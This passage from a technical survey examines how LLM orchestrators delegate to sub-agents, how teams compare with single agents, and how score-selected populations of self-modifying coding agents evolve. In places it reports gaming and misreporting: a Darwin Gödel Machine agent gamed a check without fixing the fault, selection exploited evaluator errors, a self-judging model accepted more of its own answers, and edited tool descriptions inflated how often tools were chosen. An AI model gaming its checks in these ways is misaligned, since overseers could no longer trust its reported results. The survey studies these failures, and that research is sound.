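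The term seemed to prevent a collapse. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the orchestrator quickly settled on a few tools, and its accuracy levelled off earlier and at a lower level. Moonshot provides no such direct evidence for its creation reward. However, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of parallel calls from that of using more tools.

Reinforcement learning also failed when it started from a model that hadn't first been trained to imitate example runs. Such a model made so many malformed calls that most attempts failed, and it learned to answer directly without using tools. Imitation alone gave an average score of 63.4 across eight benchmarks, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 70.5. That is a much larger gain than Wu and colleagues found, but the tasks, models and rewards all differ.

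On mathematics problems, the parallel version answered 82.3% correctly and took 529 seconds on average. A version restricted to one call at a time answered 76.5% correctly in 660 seconds. The parallel version took 20% less time but used 18% more tokens. On the two programming benchmarks, the parallel and serial versions scored almost the same.

The efficiency budget changes this trade-off. Doubling the target for tool use raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 0.8 points and token use by 13%, while halving it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and token use by 14%.

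After training, ParaManager sent about a third of its calls to each of the three models. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that it was using the models' different strengths. Equal use doesn't prove that, just as it doesn't for experts inside a language model. Better evidence comes from a test in which they replaced all three models with larger ones that ParaManager had never used. ParaManager averaged 86.5% on mathematics problems, while the best of the new models averaged 84.9% by majority vote over several attempts at each problem.

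### Choosing one agent at a time, or planning the whole team

In the puppeteer design, published by Dang, Qian and others in 2025, an orchestrator activates agents one after another based on the current state of the work. Yuan and colleagues ran the released version with their own tools and models. It scored 74.2% on the mathematics problems and used about 46,000 tokens, compared with ParaManager's 82.3% and 55,000. This outside test is useful, but it may underestimate the puppeteer because the tools and models were chosen for ParaManager.

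Sakana AI's Conductor, also from 2025, is a seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to plan how a team of models communicates. It writes instructions for the other models, which are often larger, and decides which of them see each other's work. Like ParaManager, it mainly learns to organise existing models, so neither system shows whether a controller can learn to build a useful new model.

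### Whether each sub-agent was needed

The four systems with the most detailed published rewards each leave something important unmeasured:

| System | What learns | What affects the reward | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Orchestrator | Creation and completion at first, then only the result | Total work, and whether a subtask mattered |
| Li and colleagues | Root and clones | A correct answer, minus penalties for long outputs | The number of short clones |
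| Wu and colleagues | Main agent and sub-agents | A correct answer | All running costs |
| Yuan and colleagues | Orchestrator | A correct answer, format, diversity and efficiency | Whether the extra calls helped |

None of these methods teaches a controller when to remove a permanent sub-agent, because their sub-agents last for one task at most or belong to a fixed set. In a collection of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

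The most direct way to measure what a sub-agent added is to repeat the run without it. Li and colleagues describe a reward based on this, the reward for the full run minus the reward for the same run with one clone doing nothing. They didn't use it because removing a clone changes everything the root does afterwards, including which other clones it creates, so the rest of the run has to be repeated. A run with eight clones would need eight partial reruns, and training makes several runs of every problem. Each rerun would also be noisy, since the root might succeed or fail by luck.

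During training, all four systems compare several runs of the same problem. This gives weaker evidence, because the runs that delegate may have differed from the rest before they delegated. It also can't show which of eight sub-agents helped. Switching delegation off is a cleaner test, and Wu and colleagues' trained model scored seven points lower without delegation. That drop measures the combined effect of all the sub-agents, so a few useful ones could account for the whole gain.

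## 2025–2026: How well language-model controllers decide when and to whom to delegate

A controller can also delegate without special training. Its designer writes instructions for a general-purpose language model, or sets a threshold, and the model makes the remaining decisions as it works. Researchers have tested such controllers by comparing teams with single agents, or by giving different managers the same workers.

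### Searching the pool before adding to it

*OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which any agent can create others. The parent agent can first search a pool of existing sub-agents by name or description. If none suits the task, it writes a configuration that specifies a model, instructions, tools, a description and a starting memory, and the framework adds the new sub-agent to the pool. The framework runs a temporary copy of the sub-agent for each use, so the configuration stays in the pool after the copy is deleted.

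OpenSage lets the model decide when to create a sub-agent. Li and colleagues tested it on 300 software vulnerabilities, asking the agent to write an input that triggered each one. Its success rate fell substantially when they turned off sub-agent creation. Without sub-agents, the agent's history also overflowed more often, so the framework had to summarise it 13.1 times per task instead of 6.4. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping separate histories, as with Kimi K2.5's swarm. OpenSage agents can also run several sub-agents on the same task and merge the results, but they did so on only 27 tasks and solved at most about four more of them.

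The model also gave sub-agents tools that didn't match their purpose, called tools and sub-agents that didn't exist, and wrote overly complicated instructions. Li and colleagues turned off self-generated teams for their main test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, because many of the tasks were simple and computing power was limited. In a separate test on the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro planned the work and passed the details to the cheaper GPT-5 Mini. The pair did much better than GPT-5 Mini alone and cost less than Gemini 3 Pro alone.

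### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same maximum number of steps in total. These are the average success rates on four of the benchmarks:

| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
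|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 62% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, sub-agents could research different sides of a question at once, while a single agent covered each side only briefly. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on earlier ones. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team split this work among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, even though the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory.

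*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of task structure more directly with MASBENCH, a set of synthetic puzzles whose subtasks depend on each other in known ways. With a small model as the sub-agent, teams did better than one agent on most kinds of puzzle, but not on those with long chains, in which each step needs the result of the one before. With a stronger sub-agent, most of the teams' advantage disappeared.

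Teams kept a large advantage when the puzzles contained false hints. A single agent often accepted the hints and scored close to zero. But Ke and colleagues had trained the orchestrator on such puzzles and had not trained the single agent. In their published example, the orchestrator added a final agent whose instructions helped it handle the misleading information. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same guidance.

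### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold. They fitted a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z,

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at z ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. A controller could therefore measure one agent first and consider a team only if that agent succeeds less often than this.

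The rule is a rough guide at best. The best team gained 28 points on financial analysis but only 3 on web research, although single agents averaged below 45% on both. The full model, which also includes features of the task and the team, correctly identified the best option, whether a single agent or a particular type of team, for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

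Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out further weaknesses. The term behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant under a stricter correction. In a separate check, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and Kim and colleagues compared the single agent with the best of four teams, so luck alone would favour the team.

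Chance can also create the appearance of a threshold. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its measured score falls and the team's apparent gain rises. Yang and Shi show that the slope of the gain against the measured score approaches

λ × β − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. If ability has no effect on the gain and λ is 0.8, the slope is still −0.2. Yang and Shi avoided this by judging each model's ability from its scores in other subject areas.

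The rule was tested on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted that the team would do better, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points.

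The team had a fairly generous token budget, four times the amount that was enough for three-quarters of the single-agent conversations. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on telephone problems fell from 91.3% with one agent to 10.7% with the team, which ran out of budget in 68% of conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three cases, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

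However, the orchestrator was never given the definitions of the database tools. As a result, of the orders it sent to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Some orders named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted many others. When Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but they didn't repeat the main test. Their results are strong evidence against this team, but much weaker evidence against one whose orchestrator has a description of what its workers can do.

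### When the budget is large enough

Other comparisons at similar cost have mixed results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares teams of agents with voting among many answers from a single model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, debate between agents beat voting by 1.3 points, and a method that combines several models' answers beat it by 2.7. But Yang and Shi cite one study in which a single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest, and another in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers, while costing up to ten times as much.

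Teams can also make use of more model calls than a single agent can. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct, dividing each proof into smaller goals. Extending one run of the team worked better than starting a second copy up to about 1,200 model calls. With agents working in sequence, starting a second copy was better after about 22 calls.

Running the controller also uses part of the budget. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a controller that works in four stages. It assesses what the workers have found, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. It proposes steps without access to the budget, so that it can list options that would use a lot of it before judging whether they are worthwhile. They compared it with a controller that had the same workers but chose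 each action in one step from the full history.

With a limit of 100 model calls per reasoning problem and 1,200 per programming task, the staged controller scored higher than the simpler one in all 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average, though some gains were tiny (0.4 points in one case). The simpler controller often stopped early, and on the programming tasks with GPT-5.5 it used about 18% of the calls it was allowed.

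With a smaller budget, the staged controller could do worse than the simpler one. Using Opus 4.8 with 400 calls, it scored 56.6% on the programming tasks, compared with 62.7% for the simpler controller. With 1,200 calls, it led by 67.2% to 65.3%. The controllers differed in stages, memory and history length, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. Equal numbers of calls also don't guarantee equal cost, because calls vary in length.

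### Too little delegation, and too much

Some orchestrators delegate too little. When Ke and colleagues trained a reasoning model as the orchestrator, it tended to solve the problem itself and then pass the problem to one simple sub-agent, even if that sub-agent was better at the task. An orchestrator trained from a model better at following instructions usually created three sub-agents and performed better.

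Strong models not trained as orchestrators did badly in the same framework. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 25.9% as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.0%. The best available sub-agent scored 46.4% alone, and the trained seven-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 49.0%. On mathematics problems, the trained orchestrator learned to hand everything to one sub-agent, but Ke and colleagues had already limited it to one, so it learned which sub-agent to use after they had made the main decision about team size.

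Adding agents can also improve a misleading measure of efficiency. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications. But an idle agent lowers this average. If eight agents use 800,000 tokens in total and two more use 10,000 each, the average falls from 100,000 to 82,000 even though the total rises.

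*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten orchestrators on 400 tasks. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to waiting and repeated work. A language-model judge also scored how well the orchestrators divided tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Combining was the weakest skill overall, especially for the less capable models.

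SwarmBench's orchestrators may not use tools or answer by themselves, so the test measures how well they delegate but not whether they should. The same is true of the test by Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWARENA-TEAM*. Its managers can read only text and only part of the files, so they need sub-agents for images, sound and everything else. Twelve managers directed the same workers through 41 scenarios, and programs checked the results. The overall score is

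share of tasks completed × average of four management scores.

One of these four scores is the percentage of accessible files that a sub-agent opens. No manager exceeded 50%, so sub-agents typically had access to at least twice as many files as they used. Broad access means a faulty sub-agent can do more damage. The score is easy to inflate, though, because a sub-agent that opens every file it can reach gets 100%. File access also counts for less in the total than task completion. Claude Fable 5, the best manager, completed 74.4% of tasks and scored 60.0% overall. A perfect file-access score would have raised its total to only about 69%.

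Spending more on the manager raised scores only slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46.4% for $1.70, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.0% for $43.30. Managers also failed to act on new information. One manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never put it into the finished document.

### Choosing from descriptions

A controller that picks sub-agents by their descriptions tends to choose badly when several descriptions are similar. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studies a single agent that chooses among "skills", stored instructions for particular kinds of work. Its choices got worse as the number of skills grew, and also when the skills were similar to each other. Choosing a category first and then a skill within it helped.

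Editing a component's description can also get it chosen more often, even if the component works no better. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original descriptions. The experiments tested tools, not sub-agents, but an orchestrator often chooses sub-agents from the same kind of text. If it also counted frequent use as evidence of quality, an edited description would make a sub-agent look better without improving its work.

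Gao and colleagues first had orchestrators choose among models using descriptions based on public information. They then added a language model's summaries of earlier runs, which contained general workflows, practical tips and a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses. The summaries raised GPT-5.4's average score as an orchestrator on four kinds of task by about 4 points. Removing the profiles lowered that score by 2.5 points, more than removing the workflows or the tips. The summaries also helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 tests. But the earlier runs were on SwarmBench too, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tasks.

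### Asking the worker, or asking a judge

In *AgentFugue* (2026), several agents work on the same problem and share their progress, and the system submits the answer of the agent that reports the highest confidence. This works only if agents report higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones.

Dahal and colleagues measured this by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one and checking which received the higher rating. On difficult mathematical proofs, workers using Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the correct answer higher about 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller, using the same model, did so about 88% of the time.

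That difference matters more when there are many wrong answers. Suppose a controller must choose between one correct answer and five wrong ones, and the ratings of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. Picking the highest-rated answer would succeed about 66% of the time with the controller's ratings and 21% with the workers', compared with 17% for a random choice.

The controller's advantage was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on one set of long reasoning problems. Better ratings also didn't always lead to better final choices. Among runs that had found a correct answer, the staged controller with GPT-5.5 beat a random choice among its latest candidates by 11 points on visual puzzles, compared with 3 points for the simpler controller. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro on long reasoning problems, the simpler controller chose slightly better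 than the staged one.

Dahal and colleagues didn't train the workers to please the controller, so these tests also don't show how well a judge would perform with workers selected for flattering it.

### Outcome checks and records that expire

Checking an agent's result doesn't depend on how convincing its report sounds, but it can miss part of the job. Yang and Shi's customer-service test mainly compares the final state of a database or device with the correct one. In two early runs, a language-model judge flagged about 10% and 15% of passing conversations, for example because an agent promised something the policy forbade. These are upper estimates, and nobody compared the judge's decisions with people's. The check can also favour passive agents, because an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state when the right response is to refuse a request.

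A controller can combine many such checks into a record of each component's performance, but the record describes the version that did the work, which the provider can change or withdraw. Yang and Shi lost access to one model partway through their experiment, so they had to use a later build for the remaining test and measure again what a single agent could do. Kim and colleagues could not run Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

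A long record can make a controller slower to respond when a component gets worse. Suppose a component succeeded in 80% of 200 runs, and a model update lowers its true rate to 65%. Another component succeeds 75% of the time. A controller that compares lifetime averages keeps using the first component for about 100 more tasks, which results in about ten fewer successes than if it had switched immediately. With an original record of 2,000 runs, it would take about 1,000 tasks to switch and lose about 100 successes.

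A controller can take even longer to detect that a component has improved, because it may have stopped using the component before the update. Written profiles like those in SwarmBench are harder to correct, because an update to a component can make one sentence of its profile false while the rest remains true.

A controller can reduce these errors by storing the model version with every result and retesting components after an update. *MonoScale* (2026) introduces each new agent with about 50 practice tasks, run four times each, and treats the cost of about $19.50 as a one-time expense. If ten agents use the same underlying model, all ten records may no longer be accurate after one update, and repeating the process for all ten would cost about $195.

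A smaller test may be enough to detect a large change. At the same price per run, 100 new runs would cost about $10. If the runs were independent, comparing them with 200 earlier runs would detect a fall from 80% to 65% more than three times in four. Repeated runs of the same task usually aren't independent, so the controller should spread the new runs over as many different tasks as it can.

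## 2025–2026: Agent populations that reproduce according to score

Some recent controllers make new agents by altering old ones, and an agent's score determines whether it has descendants. An error in the score can therefore pass from one generation to the next.

*Economy of Minds* is a 2026 version of Baum's Hayek machine from researchers at Harvard and MIT. Its agents all run on the same frozen language model and differ only in their prompts. One prompt specifies when the agent wakes up, and another specifies how it acts. Each agent also has some wealth and a fixed bid.

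As in Baum's auction, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward, but here only awake agents can bid. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor then bids 5, and the finished task earns 10. The planner gains 3 and the executor gains 5. If the task fails, the executor loses 5, but the planner still gains 3, even if its bad plan caused the failure. Agents in the original Hayek machine could bid less for a worse position, whereas an executor in this system can refuse a bad plan only by not waking up.

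All agents pay rent at intervals, so an agent that never works eventually runs out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones by making small changes to the richest agent's prompt or by rewriting a failed agent's prompt to correct what went wrong. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system also resets the others' wealth and repeats the task.

### What one trial can establish

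The first time a newcomer wakes up, its bid is set just above its rivals' highest bid, so it always wins its first auction and gets tested. But one trial is very little evidence. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed on 70% of tasks and the other half on 50%. One success raises the probability that a newcomer is from the better half to only 58%, and one failure lowers it to 38%.

Most newcomers probably get more than one trial, because they keep outbidding the same rivals until a later newcomer outbids them. The number of failures a newcomer can survive depends on its starting wealth. Suppose a success earns 10, each newcomer bids 6, and there is no rent. A newcomer that gains 1 per task on average still goes bankrupt about 32% of the time if it starts with 12. Starting with 60 would cut this to less than 1%, but a newcomer that loses 1 per task on average would then handle at least 60 tasks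 on average before going bankrupt. Some of the experiments had only 30 training tasks.

*Economy of Minds* proves that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best possible agent, to within the small premium that newcomers add. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that average payoffs stay the same, and that the system always has some chance of creating a nearly optimal agent. The last assumption leaves out much of the difficulty, which is writing a good prompt. Payoffs also change in practice, because an agent's income depends on what later agents bid.

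Bankruptcy doesn't always remove colluding agents either. Payments within a group cancel out, so the group can survive, or even form a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

### Best runs and typical runs

The population worked on five kinds of task:

| Task | Population | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
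| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for one agent with every tool |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best for a rival method |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one agent, 80.2 for a specialised program |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

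*Economy of Minds* concludes that its population does better on MATH than the unrestricted single agent, with 57.0% against 51.9%. But its table of ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of the system, lists 57.0% as the population's best run and 43.9% as the mean, which is 8 points below the single agent. The 51.9% is also an officially reported score, not a new run under the same conditions.

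The population improved a great deal from its starting score of 15.9%, even though its agents could write only about 128 tokens at a time. But the MATH results don't support the claim that a market of weak agents outperforms a stronger single agent. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the population scored 45.1% and the single agent 44.3%. If 45.1% is also a best run, the population's average was probably below the single agent's score.

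The paper's strongest result is on the cloud task, where reporting the best run is more reasonable. The system produces a program and a simulator calculates its cost, so an owner can run the system three times and keep the cheapest program. The average cost of 673 was also well below the rival's 930, and the population needed 30 rounds while the rival used 300.

The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one question is worth 5 percentage points. On the finance test, removing the auction lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question. Removing the repair of failed agents lowered it to 26.0%, below the 45% that the population scored before any training. The evidence that repair matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the auction.

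Another finance experiment tested whether a generalist agent with all four tools would displace specialists with one tool each. The generalist had a few descendants after about 11 tasks, but its line soon shrank back to one agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. According to the paper, this happened because the generalist's prompt filled up with general cautions, while the specialists' prompts became more precise about their own tools. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small population on one kind of task.

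### The best of twenty

A best run looks good partly because it was lucky, and the same is true of the best agent in a population. Suppose 20 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and a controller tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best agent is expected to score

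50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%.

On new tasks, the best-scoring agent would average 50% again. The inflation in its original score grows slowly with the number of candidates and quickly as tests get shorter. With 1,000 agents instead of 20, the best would score about 66%. With 20 agents and only 20 tasks each, the best would score about 71%.

Repeated selection on the same tasks makes this worse, because descendants can inherit part of the luck. Suppose an agent's code determines which of the 100 test tasks it solves. The winner solves 59 and has 20 children. Changes to each child's code give it new random outcomes on ten randomly chosen tasks but leave its success rate on new tasks at 50%. The best child will typically solve about 62 of the original tasks. After four more generations of this, the best agent will solve about 72 of them but still only half of new tasks.

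The criterion can also drift even if nothing is inherited by chance and the test stays the same. Agents in a young population may differ widely in ability. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and chance adds error with a standard deviation of 5, ability accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. Once selection has left only similar agents, with a standard deviation of 2 points, ability accounts for only 14%, so a controller that picks the highest score is selecting mostly for luck.

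### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a frozen language model run commands and edit files. In each round, a parent agent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The child joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, and no agent is ever removed from the archive for a low score.

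An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. For example, an agent that scores 40% and has one child is more likely to be chosen than one that scores 50% and has three. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen. This helped on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, where the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

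To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each SWE-bench agent on 10 tasks first, and on 50 more if it could still edit code. Only agents that scored above 40% and ranked in the top two went on to 200 tasks. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50%.

On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full set of 225. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, scored about 14% on both. If the best agent solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks in both tests, it solved only about 29% of the other 175. Part of the gap may come from which tasks were in the smaller set, but selecting agents by their scores on those tasks would also produce a gap in this direction.

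Most of the improvement on Polyglot was probably real, however. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although its search never used Polyglot tasks. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from becoming better at modifying code. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which collects the published results without rerunning the system, lists 39% on SWE-bench for a version in which the starting agent made all the modifications, which accounts for 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, reached 23%. Keeping old agents seems to have mattered more than letting the modifier improve.

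An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed a check by satisfying it without fixing the underlying fault. The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, a protection similar to the one Lenat gave part of EURISKO's code. Zhang and colleagues left making those parts editable to future work.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found it weak. They define an agent's "clade metaproductivity" as the expected score of the best agent in its family when the search ends, where the family includes the agent and all its descendants. They estimate it from the results so far:

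estimate = tasks solved by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family.

Suppose agent A solved 30 of 50 tasks (60%), and its two children solved 5 of 20 and 4 of 20. Agent B solved 20 of 50 (40%), and its two children solved 14 of 20 and 13 of 20. B is more likely to be the next parent, even though A's own score is higher, because B's family solved 47 of 90 tasks (52%) and A's solved 39 of 90 (43%).

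The controller chooses a family partly at random. It draws a number for each family from a range of plausible success rates, then picks the family with the highest number. A family with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another chance. As the budget runs down, the draws become less random.

Wang and colleagues compared the measures by checking how well each one predicted the highest score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect linear prediction, and 0 would mean no linear prediction. The first figure in each cell gives more weight to estimates based on more tests, and the second weights all estimates equally.

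| Measure used by | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 rival | 0.444 / 0.444 | 0.274 / 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 / 0.406 | 0.383 / 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 / 0.512 | 0.626 / 0.873 |

Wang and colleagues excluded the branch with the best descendant from the family's estimate to avoid using the same results on both sides of the comparison. The family measure did better in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench was small when all estimates were weighted equally.

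The correlations may also overstate the difference. A family that the controller favours gets more descendants, and the best score among many descendants tends to be higher by luck alone. Noise could explain part of the low correlations for agents' own scores. Wang and colleagues' settings allow about 55 agents on a budget of 800 tests, or about 15 tests per agent on average. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of an agent's score is then about 13 percentage points. Pooling a family's results reduces this noise, so the pooled results would predict better than an agent's own score even if each agent's true ability perfectly predicted how its descendants perform.

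Wang and colleagues also prove that a controller that knew the true clade metaproductivity could imitate a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources. The practical estimate averages scores across the family, while the true value is the expected score of its best member, so a family with one excellent agent and many failures can look poor. The controller reduces this problem by testing high scorers more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

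With 800 tests and the same starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation was clearer, at 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, and came partly from running many tests and modifications at once. The comparison was also a useful outside test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because another group ran it with different language models and it raised the starting agent's score from 40% to 53.3%.

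A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points instead of 8.2. The best comparable human-designed agent scored 39.6% on those tasks, solving one fewer. Because models may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, Wang and colleagues also ran their agent on a newer benchmark, where it scored 27.0% and the previous leader scored 24.7%. These results support the claim that the search can match human designers on such tasks, but not that it clearly beats them.

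### Later systems

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the family-based rule for choosing parents but changed how children are made. A parent normally learns from one failed task. In this system, it can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or study how an agent from another family attempted the same one. On Polyglot, this raised the score of a system built on a 35-billion-parameter model from 50.8% to 93.3%. The search also used Polyglot, so the gain may partly reflect a better fit to these tasks rather than better programming, although Liu and colleagues also report gains on other benchmarks.

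The system is more likely to test an agent on tasks that an earlier agent has failed. These tests reveal more about weaknesses, but they can change the criterion over time. Suppose an agent solves 80% of ordinary tasks and 40% of previously failed ones. If previously failed tasks make up 20% of its tests, it scores 72%. If it is created later, when they make up 60%, it scores 56%. A controller that compares the two scores directly would favour older agents over equally good newer ones.

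*Hyperagents* (2026) describes another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and claims that the system improves its own ability to improve. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the system's developers tested this ability by holding the modifying agent fixed and letting it produce several children. They chose the best child on one set of tasks and scored it on another, so that picking the winner didn't inflate its score. The tasks and the outer selection process stayed fixed in the main experiments, so the system didn't rewrite everything that determined which agents survived.

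Such tests are still uncommon. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process. Of 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 4 compared an earlier and a later version of the method from the same starting point with the same budget. Without that comparison, a later version may look better only because it began with a better agent.

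### Fresh tasks and fixed evaluators

If the controller scores each generation on new tasks, lucky results from earlier generations don't carry over into the score. In the example of the 20 equal agents, the winner would still score about 59% on 100 new tasks in each generation, but that figure would not climb to 72%. An unbiased score for the final agent also requires tasks that the controller has not used to choose anything. If it scores 20 finalists on those tasks and reports the best result, that score will again be inflated.

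New tasks cost money, so there is often reason for controllers to reuse existing ones. Reuse may do less harm than the worst case suggests. Chen and colleagues cite studies of long-running machine-learning contests that found less overfitting than theory allows. They also describe REUSE, which limits how often a system wrongly accepts a new version when it reuses test data. In experiments, it cut the share of wrongly accepted versions from as much as 20.7% to zero. A stricter test will usually also reject some real improvements, particularly small ones.

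A fixed evaluator makes scores from different generations comparable, provided the tasks are equally hard. It also prevents agents from raising their scores by changing the evaluator. But its errors remain, and selection can favor agents that exploit them. For example, if a judge accepts one in ten wrong answers when they are stated confidently, an agent that solves 50% of tasks and states every answer confidently will score 55%, even on new tasks.

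Chen and colleagues describe two real cases in which passing the evaluation did not mean success. In one, a model judging its own answers accepted more of them over time, but a hidden check found no increase in correct answers. In the other, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for. More tasks of the same kind, graded the same way, would not have exposed either problem. The controller needed a different measurement that didn't share the first evaluator's errors. A second language model from the same family may not be different enough.
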